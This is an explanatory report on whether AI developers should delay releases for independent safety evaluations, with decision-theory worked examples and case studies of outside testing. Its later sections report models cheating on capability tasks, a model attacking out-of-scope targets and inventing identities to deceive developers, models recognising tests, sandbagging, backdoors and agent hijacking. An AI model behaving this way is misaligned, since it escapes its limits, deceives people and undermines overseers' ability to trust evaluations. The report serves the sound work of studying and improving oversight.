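# Whether to wait for independent evaluations before releasing an AI system

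## What does waiting for an independent evaluation mean?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release to find out whether the systems could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether they do things nobody asked them to do. Some companies also let outside organisations run tests. The company has the system first, so its own results usually come first. The outside results may follow weeks later, sometimes after the public has access.

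Suppose a new AI system has passed all of its company's own tests, but an outside evaluator needs a few more weeks to finish. The company can release the system now, wait for the results, or start with a limited release, such as to a small group of customers or with the riskiest functions switched off. Releasing now brings the benefits sooner, along with any danger that the company's tests missed. Waiting delays the release and may gain nothing, because the evaluator may agree with the company.

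People use "waiting for independent evaluation" for several quite different things, though, and some of them would hardly help with this choice at all.

### Who decides, and what they have seen

The *developer* is the organisation that built the system and ran the first tests on it. The *deployer* is whoever decides to put the system into use. Often one company is both, as when OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT. But a bank or hospital that adopts somebody else's model is also a deployer and makes its own decision. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, business customers had no access until their own administrators switched it on, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. A government can also make this decision if the law lets it hold back a release or if it is choosing systems for its own offices.

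A developer can start using an AI system well before releasing it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that a company deploys a system once it makes it available for direct, economically relevant use, even if the only users are its own staff. A developer's use of a system in its own work, whether or not it has released the system, is called *internal deployment*. A developer that keeps a model from the public while its engineers write code with it has delayed release but has already deployed the model internally.

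These parties know very different amounts about the developer's tests. An *internal test* is one that the developer runs, and outsiders see the result only if the developer discloses it. The developer has all the results, including those from tests it never wrote up. A separate deployer mostly has the system card, the report that developers often publish with a new model. Brundage and colleagues looked at the state of practice in December 2025 and found this reporting sparse and inconsistent. Many system cards left out the methods, and some did not name the outside evaluators. Readers can also rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

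A government usually knows more about an AI system than a customer does, but less than the developer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Developers take part voluntarily, so CAISI sees only what they agree to show it. It also had no permanent legal standing when Tom's Hardware published *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that month. But its agreements allow testing in classified settings, so it may learn of dangers that the developer cannot check.

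### Confirming the developer's tests, or running different ones

An *independent evaluation* is an assessment of the system by a body that the developer does not control. An *audit* is a larger undertaking. Brundage and colleagues define it as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its stated information is accurate or that it meets a standard. They want such audits to cover internal deployment, security and how a company makes its safety decisions, with deep access to non-public material. They report that, apart from a few early examples, such audits did not yet exist at the leading AI companies. Anyone who waits for outside results today is therefore nearly always waiting for an evaluation of one system rather than an audit.

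Evaluations differ in how they treat the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, mainly distinguishes confirmation from robustness. In *confirmation*, the outside assessor checks the developer's assessment. The assessor may rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring, look for gaps in the whole argument from test results to safety conclusion, or ask whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens may show only that a model knows some microbiology, not that it could help build a weapon. In *robustness* work, the assessor examines the same safety claims using different methods, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. The Forum also lists *supplementation*, in which outside experts provide skills or capacity that the developer lacks. This supports the internal assessment but does not check it.

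This distinction matters a lot to someone deciding whether to wait. If the developer's test was badly designed, an assessor who reruns it exactly will get the same wrong answer. A review of the test's design could catch the flaw, but, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, it cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. An assessor who uses different methods will also miss some problems, but they are less likely to be the ones the developer missed.

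Sometimes outsiders can only check a developer's own evaluation. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company therefore asked outsiders to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results instead of repeating the experiments. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their comments.

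A few evaluators come up often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides the goal it is pursuing from the people who oversee it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body and works with its counterparts in other countries on guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

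No developer owns any of these bodies, but developers can still influence them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though it says that no payment depends on the result, and some decline the money. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR said in one of its reports that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR otherwise takes no payment from them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, controls its methods and write-up. It shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable findings.

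Political ties may affect what government evaluators report. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre could now change or withhold its findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

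### From finished training to general availability

Developers do not all follow the same order, and some of the steps overlap. A typical release goes roughly like this:

1. The developer trains the model and saves versions of it along the way, called checkpoints. An outside evaluator can already begin on one of these. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and SecureBio has published scores for a version known only as "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2".
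2. The developer's staff start to use the model. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before internal use could begin. An outsider would need something close to an employee's access to take part at this point. Anthropic announced an arrangement of that sort in September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic.
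3. The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, against thresholds that it has set beforehand. Outsiders can review the design of these tests, rerun them or bring their own. The Forum considers design reviews most useful early, while the developer can still change the tests.
4. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering those requests out. It then tests the safeguards, and outsiders can try to get around them.
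5. The developer decides whether to release, and usually publishes a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, the day the rollout began. OpenAI revised its alignment section six days later.
6. Access widens. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to reach ChatGPT's paying users within days. Outsiders can now test the product as customers meet it.
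7. The developer keeps changing the system. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments were snapshots, and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access for a fresh look.

An evaluator may test a system at more than one stage. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of several checkpoints of that OpenAI model before a limited group of organisations received it on June 26, 2026. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after that, and found that the model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the best-performing models refuse over 90%. So the claim that Sol had outside testing before release is true of its capabilities but not of its safeguards.

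Evaluators who wait for the release version have to hurry, but those who start earlier may test a version that nobody will ever use. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to what the public will get, but its published Sol results come from a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so readers have to rely on that statement.

### Waiting until when?

The least demanding version is to wait until an evaluation has *started*. The developer gives an outside body access to the system, then releases it before receiving any findings. The developer can truthfully say that independent experts are testing the system, but their findings come too late to inform the decision to release it. The evaluation can only help later, if someone can still act on it.

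Waiting for the evaluation to *finish* sounds clear enough, but it depends on who sets the finishing line. If the developer fixes the period in advance, "finished" may only mean that the time ran out. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra and got four, and it cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio and other evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A developer could wait for every one of these evaluations to finish and still learn much less than the word suggests. (How much even a generous evaluation can establish is a separate matter.)

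Waiting can also mean holding the release until the developer has responded to the findings. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle in which evaluators test, developers fix problems, and more testing follows before the release decision. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found safety issues in their pre-release tests and that developers dealt with them before release. A developer can also respond by explaining why it won't make a change. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

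A fix also produces a system the evaluator has not tested. Someone has to decide whether the change is small enough for the old results to still apply, or whether the evaluator should test again. Without a rule for that decision, a developer could wait through any number of rounds of testing, or stop after one and release a version that no outside evaluator has tested.

The longest wait is until the evaluation is *public*. A developer gains little from this, since it has normally seen the findings already, but publication matters to everyone else. A company that deploys another developer's system cannot act on a report it hasn't read, and the evaluator may not be free to share it. OpenAI's published sample contract terms require an outside assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They also treat work the assessor produced using a non-public model as confidential, and a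 model stays non-public until OpenAI releases it to the general public. So unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, the report can appear only after the release, and a customer who wants to read it before adopting the system has to delay adoption until then.

A government evaluator may never publish its report. According to the Associated Press, the American centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. A bank that waits for the centre's evaluation could find that only the government and the developer will see it.

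### Releases that the developer can take back

All of this matters less when a developer can reverse the release. With *hosted* access, the model stays on computers that the developer or its business partners run, and users send requests to it. If an outside evaluator reports something alarming two weeks after launch, the developer can still tighten a filter, close an account, swap in an older version or turn the model off. Withdrawing the model does not undo the effects of those two weeks of use, because anyone who used it to find a security flaw still knows about the flaw.

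*Open weights* are model parameters (the numbers that training produces) that anyone can download. Once people have copied them, the developer can take down its own download page but can't stop the copies from running on other people's machines. The weights don't include the filters that sat between the user and the hosted model, and a user with enough skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. This is why OpenAI asked what a malicious user could turn the gpt-oss models into, and why it wanted its methods for answering that question reviewed before release.

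Open weights make later evaluation easier. Outsiders can test the model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and the Forum notes that openly available models may help assessors to replicate earlier tests. These outsiders may well learn more than a rushed evaluator did before launch. Their findings can warn people and shape the next model, but the released weights cannot be recalled, so an outside evaluation can stop an open-weight release only if its results arrive beforehand.

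## When is an outside evaluation worth the delay?

An outside evaluation helps when it stops a dangerous release, but it can also do harm by stopping a safe one, and it delays every system that passes. Whether to wait depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it matters, and simple arithmetic helps a lot in weighing them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's own tests found nothing alarming, but it still thinks there is a 5% chance that its system is dangerous. Releasing a safe system has a value of 100, releasing a dangerous one has a value of −1,000, and never releasing the system has a value of 0. An outside evaluator that clears 20% of dangerous systems (a *false pass*) and fails 10% of safe ones (a *false alarm*) offers to test it. Each week of delay subtracts 2.

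The numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for a real model. The units could be millions of dollars, or anything else that puts benefits and harms on one scale.

Releasing now gives a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000, for an average gain of 95 − 50 = 45. If no evaluator is available, the developer should release.

Of 1,000 systems in the same position, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The evaluator catches 40 of the dangerous systems and clears 10. It clears 855 of the safe ones and fails 95. Releasing only the systems that pass gives a total of 855 × 100 − 10 × 1,000 = 75,500, or 75.5 per system. That is 30.5 more than releasing now, and this difference is the *value of the evaluation*. Each week of delay subtracts 2, so the evaluation is worth a wait of up to 15 weeks. If the evaluator needs four weeks, the delay subtracts 8 and the *value of waiting* is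 22.5.

A developer should hold back a system that fails this evaluation, even though most of the systems that fail (95 out of 135) are safe. A failed system still has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would lose 226 on average.

In the general case, p is the probability that the system is dangerous, B is the benefit if it is safe, L is the loss if it is dangerous, f is the rate of false passes and a is the rate of false alarms.

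- Releasing now is worth (1 − p)B − pL.
- Releasing only on a pass is worth (1 − p)(1 − a)B − pfL.
- Waiting for a pass therefore gains p(1 − f)L − (1 − p)aB, before the cost of delay.

The gain from an outside evaluation is the harm it prevents minus the benefit lost when safe systems fail the evaluation. In the example, the gain is 810p − 10.

That formula applies only when releasing without an evaluation would be the right choice, which here means p is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. Above that, a developer with no evaluator should withhold the system. An evaluation can then allow the release of a system that is probably safe, and it is worth 90 − 290p.

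| Chance that the system is dangerous | Release now | Release only on a pass | Value of the evaluation | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 87.1 | 0 | none |
| 2% | 78 | 84.2 | 6.2 | 3 weeks |
| 5% | 45 | 75.5 | 30.5 | 15 weeks |
| 9% | 1 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 31 weeks |
| 15% | −65 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 23 weeks |
| 30% | −230 | 3 | 3 | 1 week |
| 35% | −285 | −11.5 | 0 | none |

An outside evaluation is most useful when the developer can hardly decide whether to release, and it has no value when the developer is already sure enough either way. Doctors face the same problem when they choose between treating a patient, sending the patient home and ordering a test first. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out two threshold probabilities of disease for this choice and recommended testing only when the patient's probability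 falls between them. In the release example, the thresholds are about 1.2% and 31% for an instant, free evaluation, and they narrow to 2.2% and 28% for one that takes four weeks.

(The example charges for the delay whatever the verdict. That is a bit harsh on the evaluator, because nobody loses anything from the late release of a system that should never go out.)

### Results that cannot change the decision

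Now suppose the loss is 100 instead of 1,000, perhaps because the developer would notice the harm early and withdraw access before it spread. If everything else stays the same, releasing now is worth 95 − 5 = 90, while releasing only on a pass is worth 84.5, so making the release depend on the evaluation would be a mistake.

The evaluator is as accurate as before, and a system that fails still has a 30% chance of being dangerous. But releasing it has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 100, for an average gain of about 41. The developer should release whether the system passes or fails, so the evaluation is worth nothing and any wait for it is a loss. With p at 5%, a fail would change the decision only if the loss from releasing a dangerous system exceeded about 238.

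An outside evaluation is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision to release. A developer can check this before commissioning one by writing down what it would do if the system failed. If it would release anyway, because the launch date is fixed or because it trusts its own tests more, it gains nothing by waiting, however good the evaluator is. The evaluation may still be useful for other reasons, such as warning users, but those don't require delaying the release.

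### Releases that nobody can undo

The same model could cause either loss, depending on how it is released. The loss might be 1,000 if the developer releases the weights, because it can't recall them, but only 100 if it hosts the model and catches misuse early. The same evaluation would then justify waiting 15 weeks for the open-weight release and no wait for the hosted one.

Economists first worked out this effect of irreversibility for environmental damage. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, and that in such cases efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains the reasoning using a tract of land. The owner can develop it now or later, but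 can never undo the development. Before the second period begins, the owner learns whether the land would be worth more developed or wild. Waiting lets the owner use that information in the second decision, whereas developing now fixes the land's use for both periods. Cost-benefit analysts had long missed this advantage of waiting because they replaced the unknown future benefits with their average and decided immediately.

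The value they missed is the average of the best choices, made case by case, minus the best single choice made on the average:

E[max(release, hold back)] − max(E[release], E[hold back])

E means the expected value. The difference can never be negative, because a developer who learns more can still do what it would have done without the information. In the example, a perfect evaluator would let the developer release all the safe systems and none of the dangerous ones, for an average value of 95. Without an evaluation, the best choice is to release now, for an average of 45. Perfect information is therefore worth 50, and the fallible evaluator's information is worth 30.5. Economists call this gain from learning *quasi-option value*, and here it corresponds to the value of the evaluation.

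Dixit and Pindyck reached a similar idea from finance in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Their firm can build a factory now, at a cost it will never recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The right to postpone works like a stock option because it lets the firm invest later without obliging it to. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that this option value differs from the quasi-option value used in environmental economics, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. Quasi-option value is what someone who postpones gains by learning. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better off that person is with the right to postpone than with only a choice between now and never, so it cannot fall below zero. In the example, a four-week wait has a quasi-option value of 30.5 and a Dixit-Pindyck option value of 22.5.

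Confusing an evaluation's value with whether it is worth the wait leads to mistakes. If the evaluator needed 20 weeks, the evaluation would still be worth 30.5, but the loss from the delay would be 40. A developer could then truthfully call the evaluation valuable and still be right not to wait for it.

Fisher also points out that the ability to postpone a decision and the chance to learn more before making it are valuable only together. A pause in which nobody tests anything therefore gains nothing in this model.

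A wider spread of possible outcomes also makes waiting more attractive, even if the average stays the same. In Tewari's (2026) model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, more uncertainty raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of immediate deployment unchanged. The uncertainty in that model is about how good the next AI systems will be rather than how dangerous, but the same logic applies to release decisions. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some results about option value change when the choice is how much to develop rather than whether to develop. A developer that can release a system to some users and not others also faces a choice of how much.

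### How much testing is enough?

So far the evaluator has tested once and given a verdict. But the developer could ask for another round, and then another.

A US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, raised a version of this problem during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard way to compare two projectile designs was to fix the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not completely solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

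In Wald's method, the tester decides after each observation whether to accept the system, reject it or keep testing. The tester keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far would be if the system were dangerous to how likely they would be if it were safe. Testing stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit, which Wald approximated from the error rates the tester will tolerate. For 10% false alarms and 20% false passes, the limits are about 8 and 0.22. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

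QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* adds the losses from errors and further tests. The decision-maker then keeps testing only while the probability of danger lies between two cutoffs. As the loss from each test grows, the cutoffs move closer together, so people decide sooner and make more errors. If the loss from a single test is large enough, the cutoffs meet and nobody should test at all. With a loss of 1,000 for passing a dangerous system and 100 for rejecting a safe one, that happens when a test's loss reaches about 91, or 45 weeks of delay, beyond which even a perfect evaluation isn't worth the wait.

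Suppose the developer can repeat the four-week evaluation. Passing once lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 1.2%. A second evaluation could at worst raise it to 8.6%, which is still low enough to release. The possibility of a third evaluation adds some value, but less than the 8 that would be lost to four more weeks of delay, so the developer should release after the first pass.

After a fail, the probability of danger is 30%. A second evaluation is worth only 4 on its own, but if the system passes it, the probability falls to 8.6%, and a third evaluation is then worth 59. Counting that possibility, another round is well worth its four weeks. This doesn't justify testing until the developer gets the answer it wants, because the earlier fail stays in the calculation. A system that has failed once and then passed once is seven times as likely to be dangerous as one that has passed once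 and never failed.

Schuyler's objection also applies to release testing. If the testing period is fixed in advance, like the five business days planned for GPT-6 Astra, the evaluator stops on the last day whether or not the results are clear. Under Wald's rule, the evaluator could stop on the first morning after a serious finding, but would keep testing if the results were mixed.

### Weak points in the arithmetic

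The calculation above for repeated evaluations assumes that their errors are independent, but real evaluators share methods, and some rerun the developer's own tests. This overlap matters even for a single evaluation, because the system has already passed the developer's tests. If it is dangerous, the danger is likely to be hard to find. The 20% rate of false passes therefore has to apply to dangerous systems that passed those tests, not to dangerous systems in general.

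Suppose half of the dangerous systems have a flaw that neither the developer nor the evaluator knows how to look for, and the evaluator catches 80% of the rest. Then 60% of the dangerous systems pass, and the value of the evaluation falls from 30.5 to 10.5, enough to justify a delay of five weeks instead of 15. If the evaluator catches fewer than 19% of the dangerous systems, the evaluation is worth nothing. An exact rerun of a badly designed test could easily catch that few. It may make more sense to wait for an evaluator with different methods, even one with a worse overall record.

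People will also disagree about p. Someone who puts it at 1% sees no reason to wait, while someone who puts it at 9% would wait 31 weeks, and there may be no experiment that can settle the disagreement. An outsider's estimate also depends partly on which results the developer discloses. But people don't have to agree on an exact number to agree on a four-week wait, which is about the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard treats as a common minimum. That wait is worthwhile for anyone whose estimate is between 2.2% and 28%, so they can argue about whether p is above 2.2%, which is easier than arguing about its exact value.

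An evaluation can also be worthless when the possible loss is catastrophic. Suppose the loss is a million, as it might be for a system that could help someone start a pandemic. If the system has a 5% chance of being dangerous before evaluation, releasing it after a pass still loses about 11,500 on average, because the evaluator passes one dangerous system in five. The developer should therefore hold the system back whatever the result. For a pass to justify release, the evaluator would have to miss fewer than 2 in every 1,000 dangerous systems. With this evaluator and the same 5% chance, the result affects the decision only for losses between about 238 and 8,550.

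With losses that large, the answer also depends almost entirely on guesses. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the right figure for the loss is a million or ten million, or whether p is 5% or 0.05%. An unlimited loss would permanently block every release that carried any risk. It is probably more useful to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and require safeguards and evidence until the system is below it. Somebody still has to choose the maximum, but they do so openly.

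The example also assumes a failed system is never released, when developers usually try to fix what the evaluator found. Suppose a fix always works but takes five more weeks, which lowers the system's value by 10. A failed system is then worth 90 instead of 0, and the value of the evaluation rises from 30.5 to 42.7. False alarms also do much less harm, since a safe system that fails is released late instead of never. In the case where the loss was only 100, a fail could not stop the release, but it can prompt a repair, which makes the evaluation worth 6.7, or about three weeks of delay.

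Some fixes only teach a system to pass the test, without removing the danger. If the developer releases every repaired system without retesting it, the repairs need to work on at least 72% of the dangerous systems that failed. Below that, the developer would do better to abandon all the failed systems, including the safe ones.

### When other people bear the harm

All of these sums add up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who decide whether to wait usually don't. If a model helps criminals break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the damage, and the developer bears only its own losses from lawsuits, fines and departing customers.

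If the developer receives all of the benefit and bears all of the loss from delay, but only a share s of the harm, the evaluation is worth 40s − 9.5 to the developer at p = 5%.

| Share of the harm that the developer bears | Value of the evaluation to the developer | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.5 | 15 weeks |
| 50% | 10.5 | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 0.5 | none |
| 10% | 0 | none |

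A developer that bears half the harm would wait five weeks when society would want it to wait up to 15. One that bears a tenth of the harm counts only 100 of a loss of 1,000, so it is back in the case where even a failed evaluation should not stop the release. It can believe everything the evaluator reports, calculate correctly and still release a system that leaves society worse off by 226 on average. Better evaluations won't fix this, because the developer already knows enough. Either the developer has to bear more of the harm, or someone else has to make the decision.

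The economics of land use has a similar result. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that when development has environmental costs, private decision-makers invest more than is best for society. It also finds that if a planner controls only when a project begins, and the project is too big, the planner should wait for environmental costs to fall further than the social optimum would otherwise require. A government that can delay a release but cannot change what the developer releases may be in much the same position.

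Whoever decides on a release can also undervalue it. Developers don't receive all the benefits of their systems either, since users keep a good part of them, so developers' incentives depend on their share of the harm relative to their share of the benefit. An official who would take the blame for the full harm of 1,000 but get credit for only a fifth of the benefit would value an immediate release at 19 − 50 = −31. With no evaluator available, that official would block a system whose release is worth 45 to everyone combined.

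## How much can an outside evaluation establish before release?

The evaluator in the worked example clears 20% of dangerous systems and fails 10% of safe ones. No evaluator has published either rate for its pre-release tests of advanced AI systems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that better access would reduce both kinds of error, but it doesn't give a rate for either.

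Both rates are hard to measure. A hospital can give a blood test to thousands of patients and find out later who was ill. AI companies release only a few leading models a year, and evaluators have no set of dangerous models to practise on. If a model passes and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse it.

The nearest substitute is an auditing game, in which one team trains some models to hide something and another team tries to work out which ones. In December 2025, AISI reported using such a game to compare ten ways of detecting *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The organisers know which models are hiding something, so they can count the other team's errors, but only for the kinds of hiding they thought to build in.

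A developer can decide whether to wait without knowing the evaluator's exact error rates. If the chance of danger is 5%, an evaluation that catches a share c of the dangerous systems and fails a share a of the safe ones has a value of 50c − 95a. If a stays at 10%, a four-week wait is worthwhile as long as the evaluation catches more than 35% of the dangerous systems that passed the developer's own tests.

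### Ruling a danger out

It is much easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI stressed that even this result showed only the minimum the model could do.

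A model that fails a test may have needed only better tools or more computing time. AISI has found that letting an AI agent use more computing changes how capable it appears and which tasks it can solve. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the evaluator tried hard to make it succeed.

A model's success in an evaluation can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of Zero Energy without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether their public versions could break into a well-defended company.

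### Access, time and expertise

An evaluation's findings depend partly on how much access the developer gives the evaluators. With *black-box* access, they can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The developer may also switch off the safety filters or supply a version without refusal training. *Grey-box* access also gives evaluators a partial view of the model's internal calculations and lets them train it further on chosen data (*fine-tuning*). *White-box* access lets them inspect and alter all of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request.

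Fine-tuning a model can bring out dangerous behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. This matters especially for models with open weights, because users can fine-tune them too. Access to a model's internals helps evaluators look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make the model misbehave. Black-box testing has proved unreliable at finding backdoors because nobody can try every possible input.

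The developer's documents also help. If a model doesn't answer a question about pathogens, evaluators need to see its hidden instructions to know whether it lacked the knowledge or had been instructed not to answer. Full reports of internal tests could show that the developer had tested the model only with its safeguards on. A developer may instead offer only a yes-or-no statement, as when OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

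Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access and comprehensive information may be appropriate when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. A developer that delays a release for an evaluation is in that position, yet evaluators often get only black-box access. Developers have some reason to be careful, because an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Testing on the developer's premises, or through an interface that doesn't expose the weights, would reduce that risk.

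Evaluators also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The documented periods are much shorter:

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | Several | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Apollo Research and AISI | A week or less |
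| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | Four business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, or repair and rerun the ones that failed. Some tests also take a long time to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with three days who found a set-up mistake after the first run would not have time to finish a second.

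In the worked example, suppose a one-week evaluation catches half of the dangerous systems, with the same false alarms as before. After subtracting the loss from delay, it is worth 13.5, compared with 22.5 for the four-week evaluation that catches 80%. The shorter evaluation would be better only if it caught more than 68%. How long to wait depends on how much real evaluators' catch rates improve between the first week and the fourth, which nobody knows.

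In one case, an evaluator would have reported two exploitable security flaws as harmless if it had stopped a little earlier. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first concluded that attackers couldn't exploit them. Its team, which combined experts in conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, then found that attackers could exploit them by also hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI found the flaws after the product's release, though it had also had early access.

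### Three answers from one evaluation

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The estimate depends on whether a cheated task counts as a failure or a success. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, or it might have cheated because it couldn't. The problem extends beyond METR's tests. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

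Suppose a developer has decided to hold back any model that can complete a 40-hour task on its own. It would release this model under the scoring rule that gives 11.3 hours, but not under the rules that give 71 hours or more than 270 hours. Unless it had fixed the rule before seeing the results, the developer could choose the one that gives the answer it wants. A higher limit wouldn't help much, because "more than 270 hours" has no upper end. All three rules lead to the same decision only if the limit is 11.3 hours or less, in which case the developer would hold the model back.

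If nobody can say which figure is right, the developer has learned very little about whether the model is over the limit. In the worked example, an uninformative result leaves the chance of danger at 5%, so the developer should release the system, having lost the benefits of releasing it earlier. Even if half of all evaluations ended that way, whether or not the system was dangerous, a four-week wait would still be justified beforehand, because the value of the evaluation would fall from 30.5 to about 15.

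### Two tests that rank the models differently

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation to see whether it would attack targets outside the challenge. In the simulated scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models produced the responses of the tools and websites, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

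Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI ran GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of tests. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

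OpenAI had the main findings by September 3, when it published them in Astra's system card. According to the card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. The card gave no rate for Sol on this test. AISI published the 29.2% figure and the comparison with older models on September 28, more than three weeks after the card was published.

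AISI's comparison suggested that Astra respected limits less well than its predecessor, Sol, but a test by OpenAI had suggested the opposite. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Both results may be correct for the situations tested. An exact rerun of OpenAI's test would presumably have confirmed OpenAI's result.

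AISI's rate doesn't measure how likely the released product is to attack somebody. OpenAI's public safeguards are meant to block this behaviour. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and if it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the finding would be much weaker evidence about real use. But models from other companies had earlier acted against real targets after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated, so AISI could not dismiss the result.

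### Models that recognise the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed it in its chain of thought in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the same high setting. Apollo couldn't compare Astra with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

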